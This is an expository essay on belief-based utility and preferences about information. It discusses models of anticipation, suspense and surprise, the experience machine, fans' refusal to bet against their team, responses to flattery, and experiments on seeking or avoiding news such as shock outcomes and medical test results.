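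Leaving beliefs out of the model has caused a problem in finance, where continuous-time versions of the Kreps–Porteus approach are popular. Economists adopted them mainly to separate a person's attitude to risk from their willingness to move consumption between years, which helped to fit American data on consumption and stock returns. But these models also introduced a preference about when news arrives. Lazrak found that, in a broad class of them, aversion to risk or ambiguity is rigidly tied to an attitude to information. An economist who adjusts the model to fit how investors treat risk may therefore be assuming, without any evidence, that they also want news early or late.

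### Which beliefs count

A modeller who includes beliefs in the outcome has to decide which ones. Dillenberger and Raymond compare the possibilities in a model with one round of news before the result. The applicant has a prior on Monday, gets some news on Tuesday and learns the result on Friday. Total utility is the sum of the expected utilities of the external result, the beliefs around Tuesday's news and the beliefs around Friday's result. They call this additive-belief-based utility and distinguish three versions of it.

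| Version | What the feeling in each period depends on |
|---|---|
| Posterior-anticipatory | The credence after that period's news |
| Prior-anticipatory | The credence before that period's news |
| Changing beliefs | Both credences, and so the move from one to the other |

Caplin and Leahy's model is posterior-anticipatory, and the prior-anticipatory version is more general. Both versions can describe a feeling about the applicant's credence after Tuesday's news, because that is also their credence before Friday's. The prior-anticipatory version adds a feeling about Monday's credence, which no choice of information can change. So if the applicant's chances are fixed, the two versions allow the same attitudes to news.

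The prior-anticipatory and posterior-anticipatory versions differ when the applicant chooses between prospects with different chances. The prior-anticipatory version allows the Allais paradox, in which people pay more to turn a near-certainty into a certainty than expected utility theory permits. A posterior-anticipatory agent who learns everything on Tuesday can't behave this way. Dillenberger and Raymond knew of no existing model that used the prior-anticipatory version's additional freedom.

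An agent who cares about changes in belief gives up more of expected utility theory than one who cares only about the resulting beliefs. The independence axiom here applies to mixtures of packages, each combining some odds of getting the job with a source of news about it. In the posterior-anticipatory version, independence holds for all such packages, as long as the agent learns on Tuesday which one they have. In the changing-beliefs version, it has to hold only among packages with the same overall odds.

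Mixing in another package can change Monday's credence. Hearing on Tuesday that the chances are even is good news to someone who started at 0.2 and bad news to someone who started at 0.8, so the value of a Tuesday belief depends on the lottery it came from. But if the overall odds stay fixed, the agent still ranks sources of news by the expected utility of the posteriors they produce. A utility function can therefore describe how this person decides whether to open a letter, even if no single function of their Tuesday beliefs explains which jobs they apply for.

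Of these versions, only the changing-beliefs one can explain why an applicant would rather hear everything at once than get a hint first, but not mind whether the news comes on Tuesday or Friday. In a 2009 model by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, a fall in credence hurts more than an equal rise pleases. Suppose it hurts twice as much, and a rise of 0.1 is worth 0.1 points. An applicant at 0.5 who hears everything at once gains 0.5 or loses 1, for an average of −0.25. If a hint first moves them to 0.75 or 0.25, they lose 0.125 on average. They then lose another 0.1875 on average from the final news, whichever way the hint went. The total is −0.3125, which is worse than hearing everything at once.

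No anticipatory version can produce this pattern. If the applicant is indifferent between knowing on Tuesday and on Friday at every possible credence, the curve for their feelings must be a straight line, so they don't mind hints either. Kőszegi and Rabin showed that their agents prefer to get news all at once when there are two possible results and the pain or pleasure is proportional to the change. Dillenberger and Raymond confirm Kőszegi and Rabin's conjecture that this holds for any number of results, but also show that the preference can fail when large changes matter less than proportionally and losses hurt only slightly more than gains please.

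### Paying attention to the question

A person can worry about something at breakfast and forget about it by lunch without changing their credence. A utility function that depends only on credences assigns both states the same utility. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2022) uses a theory in which utility also depends on how much attention a person pays to their beliefs. Its central idea is the information gap, a specific question that the person is aware of and can't answer. People are curious about some of these questions and may be indifferent to others about which they are just as uncertain.

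Golman and colleagues found in experiments that people were more inclined to get information when it seemed more important, even though they had no decision to use it for. They were also more inclined to get it when the gap in their knowledge had opened recently and was therefore more prominent in their minds, and when they expected better news.

The result about recency is the hardest to explain with a curve over credence alone. A model could multiply the applicant's nervousness by a number between 0 and 1 for how much the job is on their mind. If that number is 0.1 on the beach and 1 after a friend asks whether the firm has written, the news is worth ten times as much after the question, even though the applicant's credence is 0.5 throughout. One utility function can fit both choices only if the outcome includes attention as well as belief.

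The result about favourable news is evidence that nervousness isn't the only motive. The nervousness penalty, 4q(1 − q), is the same at a chance of 0.9 as at 0.1, so nervous applicants should be equally keen to hear in either case. The hopeful applicant fits the result better, because avoiding the news is worth 0.05 to them at a credence of 0.9 but 0.22 at 0.1, so they need much less reason to open the letter when their chances are good. Another possible explanation is attention, since hearing bad news makes it difficult to think about anything else.

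### Murder mysteries and live sport

Armstrong later gave more everyday examples of wanting not to know. He would rather not learn the killer's identity at the start of most murder mysteries, and definitely not at the start of a murder-mystery dinner. Many people enjoy watching sport live, but far fewer watch old matches whose result they already know. He considered the reply that these people just enjoy the experience of learning, which is close to Kosoy's reply about the job applicant. He argued that even if this is right, anyone trying to maximise their enjoyment would still have to control what they know.

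The reader of a mystery wants to find out who the killer is, but gradually. A single curve that bends the same way throughout can't describe this preference. If it were convex, the reader would want the killer's name on the first page, and if it were concave, they would rather the book never revealed it. Ely and colleagues therefore make utility depend on the whole path of a person's beliefs, and define two ways a path can be exciting.

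A moment is suspenseful if the person's beliefs are about to change a lot, and surprising if they just did. Suppose a mystery novel has two suspects, a butler and a maid, and let q be the reader's credence that the butler is guilty. In the simplest version of the model, up to a constant factor, suspense is the standard deviation of the next value of q, and surprise is the distance between q and its previous value. The reader's utility is the total suspense or surprise over the whole book.

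Here are four ways to write a two-chapter book in which the suspects start at even odds and the last chapter settles any remaining doubt.

| After chapter one, q is | Expected suspense | Expected surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 0.15 or 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The top row, a spoiler, scores as badly as the book in the next row, whose opening chapter contains no clues. Ely and colleagues show that, in general, revealing everything at once produces the least possible suspense and surprise, no matter when it happens. Their reader's taste is thus the opposite of the one Kőszegi and Rabin describe.

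Ely and colleagues say that an author who wants suspense has a "budget of variance". The expected variances of the chapters add up to the same total however the clues arrive, as long as the book ends by naming the killer. Here that total is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the author creates the most suspense by dividing the total equally among the chapters, as in the bottom row of the table.

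If each chapter of a longer book resolves an equal share of the uncertainty, the plot follows a familiar pattern in which most chapters strengthen the case against the leading suspect and a few reverse it. Reversals become rarer and larger as the book goes on. With ten chapters, the first leaves the reader 66 per cent sure of one suspect's guilt. The second has a 15 per cent chance of reducing that figure to 28 per cent. By the end of chapter nine the reader is 97 per cent sure of one suspect, but in 3 per cent of such books the last chapter proves them wrong.

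Ely and colleagues conclude that most existing sports can't be as suspenseful as possible. In the most suspenseful contest, uncertainty about the result would fall steadily, but in football it rises when a losing team equalises. They suggest that uncertainty would fall steadily if the last team to score won and the goal shrank as the match went on.

The averaging rule limits how often an author can surprise readers. If the evidence makes a Bayesian reader 90 per cent sure that the butler did it, the butler must be guilty in 90 per cent of such books. If the maid were always guilty instead, readers would soon learn to ignore the clues. To surprise them sometimes, the author has to write some dull books in which the obvious suspect is guilty. For the same reason, viewers of a channel that showed only matches with great comebacks would come to expect them.

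Casinos are another application. A gambler could replace an evening of small bets with one large bet that has the same probability of each total win or loss. Someone who cares only about the money should be indifferent between the two, or prefer the large bet if they also value their time. A gambler who enjoys watching the odds move has a reason to prefer the small bets. Caplin and Leahy had already made the related point that people might bet on their own team to make the match more suspenseful.

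The nervous applicant dislikes uncertainty and the reader of mysteries enjoys it, though the same kind of quantity measures it in both cases. Timing explains part of the difference, since the applicant's doubt will last all week while the reader's may end on the next page. The stakes also matter. Ely and colleagues accept that a person with nothing at stake will feel little suspense, and that someone awaiting the outcome of surgery will not find the suspense entertaining. Their formula leaves out this change from pleasure to dread, so a modeller would have to add it separately.

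Suspense also depends on what a spectator might have come to believe but didn't, so the outcome has to include those possible beliefs as well as the spectator's actual credences. Two spectators may have held identical beliefs throughout a match, but one may have felt more suspense because more of the points could have gone the other way and changed the odds. This is one reason Ely and colleagues' model of suspense falls formally outside additive-belief-based utility. In that framework, an agent assigns a value to each change of belief and averages the values. In the suspense model, the agent averages the squared changes first and then takes the square root.

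Some evidence suggests that people respond to suspense and surprise as the definitions predict. *Unscripted drama* (Forrest, Tena and colleagues, 2019) analysed close to 50,000 minute-by-minute observations of television audiences for English Premier League football and found that suspense and surprise partly explain audience size. A laboratory study, *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021), used a task based on blackjack to create different patterns of suspense, and its results supported Ely and colleagues' definition. However, Nicholas Christenfeld and Jonathan Leavitt claimed in 2011 that readers prefer stories with spoilers. Ely and colleagues point out that this happened only when the experimenters announced the spoiler, not when it was part of the text, so the readers may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters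 wanted.

The football audiences also responded to what Forrest and colleagues call shock, which neither definition covers. Shock is the difference between the current probabilities of each result and the probabilities before the match. Surprise is only the change from what the viewer believed a moment ago, so it fades as soon as the odds stop moving. An underdog that scores early and keeps its lead may cause little surprise in the second half, but the shock remains. To represent the appeal of shock, the outcome would have to include what the viewer believed before kick-off.

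## What the sports fan and the flattered person value

One of Armstrong's examples was the supporter who feels good when their team wins. Viewers who enjoy suspense may be happy with any close match, but a supporter also cares who wins it. The supporter might want the win itself, the belief that the team won, the pleasure of believing it, or the knowledge that it won. A fan who gets one of these usually gets the others too, so they are easy to confuse.

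### Four utility functions for one match

Suppose a fan assigns 10 points to getting what they want and 0 to not getting it. If we ignore draws and assume the fan has no doubts once the match is over, there are four possible cases.

| | Wants the win | Wants the belief | Wants the pleasure | Wants the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won, fan believes it won | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Won, fan believes it lost | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
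| Lost, fan believes it won | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lost, fan believes it lost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every column is a utility function, since a fan can rank lotteries over the four cases by that column's expected value without breaking any axiom. The fan who wants the win doesn't need an enlarged list of outcomes, because "the team won" is an external outcome. The other three fans have a utility function only if the outcomes include what the fan believes or feels.

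The columns for belief and pleasure are identical because the table assumes that pleasure always follows belief, but a fan with a high fever may be sure that the team won and feel nothing. The column for knowledge assumes that the fan learned the result in a normal way, such as by watching the match. Someone who reads last year's report by mistake and concludes that the team won doesn't know that it won, even if it did. The table leaves out a related preference for knowing the result, whatever it was. A fan with that preference would also assign 10 points to the last row.

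Two imaginary pills distinguish the four preferences. The belief pill makes the fan certain that the team won, regardless of the result or any contrary evidence. The elation pill gives the fan the pleasure of a victory without changing any belief. Suppose the team has an even chance of winning, and a fan who doesn't take the belief pill will hear the true result. The expected utilities are then as follows.

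| What the fan wants | No pill | Belief pill | Elation pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The win | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The belief | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| The pleasure | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| The knowledge | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A fan who wants the belief would give up as much as 5 points for the belief pill, and one who wants the knowledge would give up as much as 5 to avoid it. A fan who wants only the win has no reason to take or refuse either pill, since neither affects the match. The averaging rule that limits Bayesians does not apply to the belief pill or to wishful thinking.

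Most fans probably want a mixture of the win, the pleasure and the knowledge. Suppose a fan assigns these 6, 3 and 1 points. Without a pill, this fan expects 5 points. With the belief pill, they expect 6, of which 3 come from the chance of a win and 3 from the pleasure. They take the pill even though the win matters more to them than the pleasure and knowledge combined. Taking it therefore doesn't prove that a person is indifferent to the truth. Now suppose the choice is between the pill and a better goalkeeper who raises the chance of winning to 0.7. The same fan expects 7 points with the goalkeeper and would choose him, while a fan who wants only pleasure would choose the pill.

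### Caring about a match one can't affect

Supporters contribute nothing to a win, but this doesn't rule out their having a utility function, because a utility function ranks outcomes whether or not the agent can affect them. The sailor in the earlier example can't control whether the boat is seaworthy but still prefers that it is. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats the objects of desire as possible states of the world, and its examples include wanting one's friends to be happy and wanting it not to rain tomorrow.

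A fan's preference about an outcome they can't affect makes no difference to their decisions. If the team has an even chance whatever the fan does, wanting the win adds 5 points to the expected utility of both watching at home and going to the pub, so the fan chooses between them on other grounds. The preference would matter if the club asked supporters to help pay for a striker. A fan about to leave on a long voyage, who will never hear how the season ended, might still contribute. That would be good evidence that they want the team to win, since they will get neither the belief that it won nor the pleasure of believing it.

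A utility function that assigns 10 points to a win implies nothing about how the fan will feel after the match. Why people have strong feelings about events beyond their control is a question for psychology.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick described something like a lifelong version of the belief pill in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that can stimulate the brain to produce any experience a person wants. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached, convinced that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would have good reason not to plug in for life, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. He suggested that people want to do certain things as well as have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank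 isn't any particular kind.

A football fan in the machine could enjoy forty years of championships in a league that doesn't exist. They would have the belief and the pleasure without the wins or the knowledge. Someone who refuses to enter must therefore want something other than belief and pleasure, but we can't tell what from the refusal alone. They may want real victories, or they may just hate the idea of being wrong about everything.

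Nozick's target was hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for its own sake. Psychological hedonism is the different claim that only people's own pleasure and pain ultimately motivate them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assumes neither, since it uses "utility" for whatever the agent wants. In its example, a soldier who chooses a painful death to save comrades can assign a high utility to saving them, despite not living to enjoy the result. Kosoy's appeal to pleasure in the case of the job applicant doesn't commit her to hedonism either, and in the same exchange she called maximising pleasure a notoriously bad idea.

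A psychological hedonist might reply that people refuse the machine because the thought of the tank is unpleasant and refusing relieves that discomfort. But a user would forget the discomfort as soon as the machine started and then have decades of bliss, so someone who wanted the most pleasure over a lifetime would accept the brief discomfort. To keep the reply, the hedonist has to adopt a different theory, that people choose whatever is most pleasant to contemplate now.

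Someone who holds only that pleasure is what is good for people has an easier reply. They can say that refusing the machine is a mistake. On this view, people have learned to avoid deception because it usually ends badly, and the aversion persists in an imaginary case where it serves no purpose. Readers may also worry that the machine will break down, though Nozick asked them to assume that it won't. These are reasonable defences of hedonism about well-being, but they don't change what the refuser wants, so they don't affect which utility function the refuser has.

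People may also refuse the experience machine because they are attached to the life they have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine by mistake and could either stay in it or return to reality. When he told them that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, nearly nine in ten chose to stay. When he told them nothing about their real life, about half stayed, and the result was similar when he said they were really rich artists living in Monaco. If nearly everyone cared most about contact with reality, far more of the students should have left.

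In 2014, the philosopher Dan Weijers tried to change the example so that people's attachment to their present lives would not affect their answers. In a version close to Nozick's own, more than four in five respondents refused the machine, though some gave reasons that the example was meant to exclude. He then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent about half of his life in a machine, so that neither option was more familiar to him, and asked what would be best for the stranger. Opinion was almost evenly divided.

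These surveys are evidence against Nozick's assumption that almost everyone would put reality first. They are much weaker evidence that people want only pleasure. A student who stays in the machine may do so to keep their friends, even if those friends turn out not to exist. The question of what is best for a stranger is about well-being, and someone could answer "the machine" while refusing it for themselves. If people have different utility functions, some giving reality a large weight and others a small one, we would expect their answers to be divided.

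The futurist Gregory Stock predicted that pills would one day reproduce the joy of scientific discovery and be more fun than doing real science. In the essay "Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)" (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and the founder of LessWrong, agreed that such pills might be possible but said he would make sure never to take them. In his view, a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody takes joy in it.

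A simple function for this preference multiplies the two parts. Let r be 1 if the discovery is real and 0 if it isn't, let j be the amount of joy, and let the utility be r × j. The pill may produce a joy of 10, but r is 0, so the pill is worth 0. A real discovery that brings a joy of 4 is worth 4. A real discovery that nobody enjoys is also worth 0, which may be harsher than Yudkowsky intended, since he claimed only that full value needs both parts. A function that adds a value for truth to a value for pleasure can't behave this way, but expected utility theory doesn't require addition. It requires only that the description of the outcome include both the discovery and the joy.

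### How results make fans feel

Dolton and MacKerron (2018), in *Is Football a Matter of Life and Death*, measured the pleasure and pain of real supporters. Their paper, which they marked as preliminary, uses answers from the phone app Mappiness. The app prompts people at random moments, usually twice a day, to rate how happy they feel on a slider and say where they are, who is with them and what they are doing.

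The app didn't ask which team people supported, so Dolton and MacKerron inferred it from their locations. They treated a user as a likely spectator if the user reported being at a sporting event on a match day and the phone was within 500 metres of the centre of a football stadium. They assumed that someone seen at several matches supported the team that appeared most often, and that someone seen only once supported the home team. They then compared each supporter's happiness in the hours around that team's matches with the same person's usual level, allowing for activity, company and time of day. The analysis covered 2,085,410 answers from 32,201 people.

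The estimates below are for the first hour after a match, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Expected to win" means that the bookmaker William Hill rated a win at least as likely as a loss.

| | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All supporters | +3.9 | −3.2 | −7.8 |
| At the stadium | +9.8 | −3.1 | −14.0 |
| Not at the stadium | +2.4 | −3.2 | −7.2 |
| Expected to win | +3.1 | −4.1 | −10.0 |
| Not expected to win | +7.0 | −1.9 | −6.3 |

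For comparison, working or studying lowered happiness by 2.9 points and lying ill in bed lowered it by 19.2. A loss still lowered happiness by about 3 points in both the second and third hours, while most later estimates for a win were too small to distinguish from zero.

A loss hurt fans about twice as much as a win pleased them, even in the first hour. If we ignore draws, a team would therefore have to win about two matches in three for the wins to make up for the losses in that hour, which most teams can't do. To explain why people follow football anyway, Dolton and MacKerron suggest, among other things, that fans overestimate their team's chances, that the app misses the moments of greatest joy because fans don't answer their phones just after their team scores, and that fans enjoy the company and the spectacle.

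A hobby that lowers happiness looks irrational partly because Dolton and MacKerron treat utility, well-being and happiness as the same thing. A fan who wants the team to win may follow it for reasons other than feeling good. But wanting the win doesn't fully explain why fans watch, since watching doesn't help the team, and a fan who wanted nothing else could stay at home and never check the score. The explanation also seems to require some wish to know, which Dolton and MacKerron list as the value of finding out "how the story ends".

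Nearly everyone who answered after a match presumably knew the result, so the win, the belief and the knowledge occur together in these data. The study is good evidence that results affect pleasure, but not of which of the four things fans want. The betting odds offer a way to separate belief from pleasure. After a win, supporters of a favourite and of an underdog are equally certain that their team won, but the underdog's supporters gained 7.0 points and the favourite's only 3.1. This would fit Kőszegi and Rabin's model, in which pleasure depends on the change in a person's belief. However, the standard errors of the two estimates are 2.2 and 1.3, so the difference could be due to chance.

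### Refusing free money

A fan's choices can reveal things that happiness ratings can't. In *Betting Your Favorite to Win* (2016), Carey Morewedge, Simone Tang and Richard Larrick offered people bets against the presidential candidate or sports team they wanted to win. Such a bet is a hedge because it pays out when the person is disappointed. In two of the studies, more than 45 per cent of college sports fans, some of them about to attend the match, turned down a free bet that would have paid them a real $5 if their team lost. In a talk on the same research, *Putting All of Your Eggs in One Basket* (2015), Morewedge reported that 46 per cent of basketball fans entering a game refused either $5 or goods of similar value.

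None of the four preferences explains this. The bet doesn't change the team's chances, so a fan who wants the team to win should take the bet. A fan who wants pleasure should take it too, because $5 makes a defeat slightly less miserable. The bet gives no information about the match, so it doesn't change what the fan believes or knows. Optimism can't be the reason either. A fan who was certain of victory would think the bet worthless, but would lose nothing by accepting it. The researchers also found that the reluctance remained when they controlled for optimistic beliefs.

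They also tested less obvious explanations. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Most people won’t bet against favorite candidates, teams*, they found no sign that fans were superstitious, feared reprisals, or objected to profiting from other people's suffering. Fans were quite willing to bet on outcomes that would make the opposing team's supporters miserable.

Morewedge, Tang and Larrick conclude that the bet threatens what fans believe about themselves. Accepting it would give them evidence that they are less devoted than they thought, and they would rather not have that evidence. This is a preference over beliefs, but the belief is "I am a loyal supporter", not a belief about the score. If the team has an even chance of losing, the free bet has an expected value of $2.50. A fan refuses when thinking of themselves as loyal is worth more to them than that. More fans accepted when the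 payment was larger, as we would expect if they were weighing money against loyalty. They were also more willing when the money would go to charity, perhaps because a charitable bet is weaker evidence of disloyalty.

A utility function can represent a fan's refusal to bet against their team if the outcomes include loyalty. A fan may well find "lost, and I had bet against them" worse than "lost, and I hadn't", even with $5 added. *Betting Your Favorite to Win* describes the refusal as a violation of dominance, the principle that one should not choose an option that is worse in some cases and better in none, but this is true only if the outcomes are limited to money and match results.

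Another possible explanation is that fans want to *be* loyal, whatever they believe about themselves. A third imaginary pill, which makes the fan forget placing the bet, would distinguish the two explanations. Someone who cares only about their self-image would take the bet and the pill, while someone who cares about loyalty would still refuse the bet. The closest real evidence comes from *Disloyalty aversion* (Tang, Morewedge and colleagues, 2017), which found in seven studies that people were more reluctant to bet on the failure of someone close to them than on their own failure. The reluctance persisted when the bets were private, so concern for reputation is unlikely to explain it. But people who bet in private still know what they did, so the result fits both the wish to be loyal and the wish to think oneself loyal.

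Kossuth, Powdthavee and colleagues (2020), in *Does it Pay to Bet on Your Favourite to Win?*, asked whether refusing to hedge makes fans happier. They gave 94 England supporters £3 each before each of six matches at the 2018 World Cup. Some could keep the money or bet it on England, the opponent or a draw. For others, a coin toss decided whether it went on England or the opponent. When participants could choose, they backed England 52.6 per cent of the time and the opponent 17.2 per cent.

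The random assignment helps to separate pleasure from loyalty, because a person whose bet was decided by a coin toss has done nothing disloyal. After an England defeat, happiness among supporters who had chosen to back England fell by between 0.5 and 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, compared with those who had kept their £3. In the analysis that compared each person with themselves, happiness fell by about 0.7 points among those the coin had assigned to England and did not measurably fall among those assigned to the opponent. After an England win, the bet made no clear difference to anyone's happiness.

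If these supporters wanted pleasure, most of them chose badly, perhaps because they predicted their feelings badly. Those who backed England expected their happiness to rise from 5.16 to 6.07 after a win and to drop from 4.95 to 3.07 after a defeat, but the real changes were smaller in both directions. Supporters whom the coin had assigned to the opponent expected an England win to leave them slightly less happy, but it didn't. Kossuth and colleagues therefore think that fans overestimate how bad it feels to bet against their own side. Either the supporters who bet on England wanted to be loyal, or they wanted pleasure and misjudged how to get it. The comparison is too small to settle much, with only 74 observations of people assigned to England and 83 of people assigned to the opponent.

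### False compliments

Armstrong also mentioned that people accept false compliments. Suppose an amateur singer with a poor voice asks a friend for an opinion, and the friend calls the performance beautiful. The singer is delighted, for one of at least three reasons.

The singer may be mistaken. They want to sing well and are pleased because they take the friend's words as evidence that they do, just as a sailor would be pleased to hear that a leaky boat was sound. In that case, they value an external outcome and would be better off with an honest friend, who might persuade them to take lessons.

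Or the singer may enjoy the attention. They know the praise is exaggerated, but they like that someone came to listen and took the trouble to be kind. Flowers would have pleased them as much. Their pleasure doesn't depend on what they believe about their voice, though they may care whether the friend's affection is real.

Finally, the singer may want to believe that they sing well, whether or not they do. Only this last preference is about beliefs. Even here, as with the fan, one can separate the belief from the pleasure it brings by asking whether the singer would take a pill that produced only the pleasure.

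A singer who wants the belief can't get it from a compliment they recognise as empty, just as the job applicant would learn nothing from a friend who always said "promising". A false compliment works only if the singer is at least partly taken in. A delighted singer may therefore both be mistaken and want the belief, and an observer can't tell from their reaction which explains the delight.

A more revealing test would let the singer choose in advance whether the friend will be honest or always flattering, and then make the singer forget the choice. A singer who wants to sing well would choose honesty, while one who wants to believe they sing well would choose flattery. One who enjoys the attention would be content with either, as long as the friend kept coming.

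In 2010, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published the best-known experiments on insincere praise. They showed people a leaflet from a department store that praised its readers' sense of fashion. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that participants overwhelmingly recognised this as flattery meant to sell clothes. According to the university's account, HKUST (2010), participants who had only five seconds to answer each question about the store rated it and its leaflet far more highly than those who could take as long as they liked.

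In another experiment, Chan and Sengupta offered participants a choice between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. The share who took the flattering store's coupon was 54 per cent among those who chose immediately and 80 per cent among those who chose three days later. They explain the difference by supposing that people have two attitudes at once, an automatic liking for the store and a considered judgement that corrects for the flattery, and that the correction fades over time while the liking remains.

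They also varied how participants felt about themselves before reading the leaflet. Flattery had less effect on the automatic attitudes of those who had just written about one of their good qualities, and more effect on those who had written about something they wanted to change. This suggests that the praise met a need to think well of oneself, which writing about a good quality had already partly met.

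These results count against the other two readings, at least in their simple forms. The participants weren't simply mistaken, because they recognized the flattery and its purpose, though the rushed answers suggest that this knowledge didn't affect part of their response. They are also unlikely to have liked the flattery for the attention, since a printed leaflet involves no attention to any particular reader. The effect of writing about oneself fits the remaining reading, that people want to believe good things about themselves.

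But it fits a weaker explanation equally well. Praise may briefly make people feel good, and they may then associate that feeling with the store, much as they might come to like a shop that plays pleasant music. They would only need to like the feeling, without having any preference about what to believe. The experiments measured attitudes to the store and choices between coupons, but participants never had to choose between flattery and an honest opinion of their clothes.

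## When people pay to know and when they pay not to know

Other researchers have let people choose whether to hear a piece of news, and recorded who accepted, who refused and how much they would pay. The cleanest experiments use an event that nobody can still influence and that everyone will find out about within the hour, which rules out hidden uses for the news.

### Waiting for an electric shock

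Falk and Zimmermann (2016), in *Beliefs and Utility*, told participants in Bonn that they might receive 30 painful but medically harmless electric shocks. Each participant picked five envelopes from a set of ten, of which five held a red card and five a blue one. In the basic version, participants who picked three or more red cards would get the shocks, so each had a 50% chance. The shocks would begin after 15 minutes, and participants chose whether the experimenter opened their envelopes immediately or after 12 minutes. Knowing earlier could not help them avoid the shocks, and even those who waited would have three minutes to brace themselves.

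Of the 92 people who faced this choice, 76 per cent wanted to know immediately. Their chance of shocks ranged from below 1 per cent to above 99 per cent, but this made no clear difference to what they chose. Most of them were therefore unlike the hopeful but nervous applicant, who avoids news when a good result is very unlikely. However, with only about 30 people at each level of risk, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

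Distraction mattered more. Falk and Zimmermann gave another 60 people a general-knowledge quiz with cash prizes, and interrupted it after four minutes to ask when they wanted the news. Half knew that the quiz would continue during the 12-minute wait, and the other half knew that they would sit in front of the shock machine with nothing to do. Of those with nothing to do, 80 per cent wanted to hear immediately, compared with about 48 per cent of those with a quiz to return to.

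Falk and Zimmermann tested whether the quiz players had put off the news just to keep their concentration by running the same comparison with a €2 prize at stake instead of the shocks. Of those with a quiz to return to, 69 per cent wanted the news immediately, compared with 62 per cent of the others. So the quiz made people put off the news only when they had something to dread. Since everyone in the shock version had a credence of 0.5, this is further evidence that the outcome has to include attention as well as belief.

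Another 93 people chose between seeing all five cards at once and seeing one card every three minutes. About 90 per cent wanted them all at once, compared with the 76 per cent who preferred early news to late. Falk and Zimmermann infer from the difference that people dislike piecemeal news as such, as Kőszegi and Rabin's model predicts. This is their least secure finding. Zimmermann had found no such dislike in an earlier experiment about money, and the abstract of the published version, *Attention and Dread* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2024), reports the results on timing, distraction and odds but not this one.

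### Clues about a ten-dollar prize

News can also differ in which result it is better at confirming. In *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond studied this with 700 participants at the University of Michigan. An experimenter rolled a die under a cup, which gave each participant an even chance of having won $10. Everyone would learn the result about half an hour later, when someone lifted the cup. In the meantime, a computer given the result could show each participant a coloured ball as a clue.

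With one clue, the computer showed a red ball half of the time if the participant had won, and a black ball in all other cases. A red ball, which had a probability of 1/4, proved that the participant had won. A black ball lowered their credence in winning from 1/2 to 1/3. Another clue worked the opposite way and could prove a loss but not a win. Each participant chose once between two clues, and the table gives the results for groups in which one of the two was worthless.

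| Clue | Credence in winning after good news | Credence after bad news | Chose it over a worthless clue | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the result | 1 | 0 | 70% | 7.6 cents |
| Can prove a win | 1 | 1/3 | 87% | 24.2 cents |
| Can prove a loss | 2/3 | 0 | 72% | 11.3 cents |
| Equally reliable both ways | 0.79 | 0.21 | 81% | 16.3 cents |

The premium is the average payment that participants required to switch to the worthless clue, taken across all participants and counted as negative for those who already preferred that clue. The sums are small, but the prize was worth only $5 on average and the wait was short. The clue that could prove a win earned a higher premium than the full answer, although it gave less information. If participants had valued the clues for their use in making a decision, the full answer would have been worth at least as much.

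When 78 other participants chose directly between the clue that could prove a win and the one that could prove a loss, 79 per cent took the first. Hope can explain this preference, because the hopeful applicant's feeling, √q, averages 0.68 after the first clue and 0.61 after the second. Nervousness can't explain it, because with the penalty of 4q(1 − q) from the earlier example, both clues reduce the average loss from 1 to 0.67.

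The design rules out several other explanations. Participants who misread the probabilities might have chosen a clue by mistake, so Masatlioglu and colleagues displayed the chance of winning after each colour of ball and asked comprehension questions before the choice. Participants also probably had no practical use for early news. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) point out that anyone should want early news about their income because it helps them plan their spending. A $10 prize is income, but participants had to stay in the laboratory until the cup was lifted, so they had nothing to plan.

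Nearly a third of those who could have had the full answer preferred to learn nothing. Masatlioglu and colleagues ran a second experiment in which each of 250 participants made five choices. They offered the 54 who had turned down the full answer a choice between an even-handed clue and one that revealed more but was better at confirming wins. Someone who disliked all information would take the even-handed clue, but 56 per cent took the more revealing one. The group was small, so this result only hints that some people who refuse news want to avoid only bad news.

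### Refusing medical results

Some people will pay to avoid a medical diagnosis, where the stakes are much higher than in experiments with laboratory prizes. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) describes an experiment in which Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff offered participants tests for two types of herpes virus. Both types are incurable, but most participants considered type 2, which is sexually transmitted, more serious. Five per cent gave up $10 to avoid learning their type 1 result, and 16 per cent did so for type 2.

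People miss a lot of medical information without trying to avoid it, but laziness and forgetfulness don't explain why someone would turn down $10 to hear a result. Golman and colleagues also cite a survey by Sullivan, Lansky and Drake of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18 per cent never went back for the result. Only 23 per cent of these said they had stayed away out of fear, which is about 4 per cent of everyone who took the test. Some of the others may have been embarrassed to admit to fear, but others presumably forgot or couldn't spare the time.

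The best-known field evidence concerns Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age. The child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the gene, and a test can detect it decades before any symptoms. In 2013 Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey reported that few people at high risk take the test. Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2019), in *Measuring Information Preferences*, put the figure at 7 per cent and add that health insurance generally pays for the test. The result could affect major decisions, such as whether to have children and how long to keep working. If the other 93 per cent decline the test simply because they don't want to know, their dread of a bad result must outweigh the practical value of learning either result.

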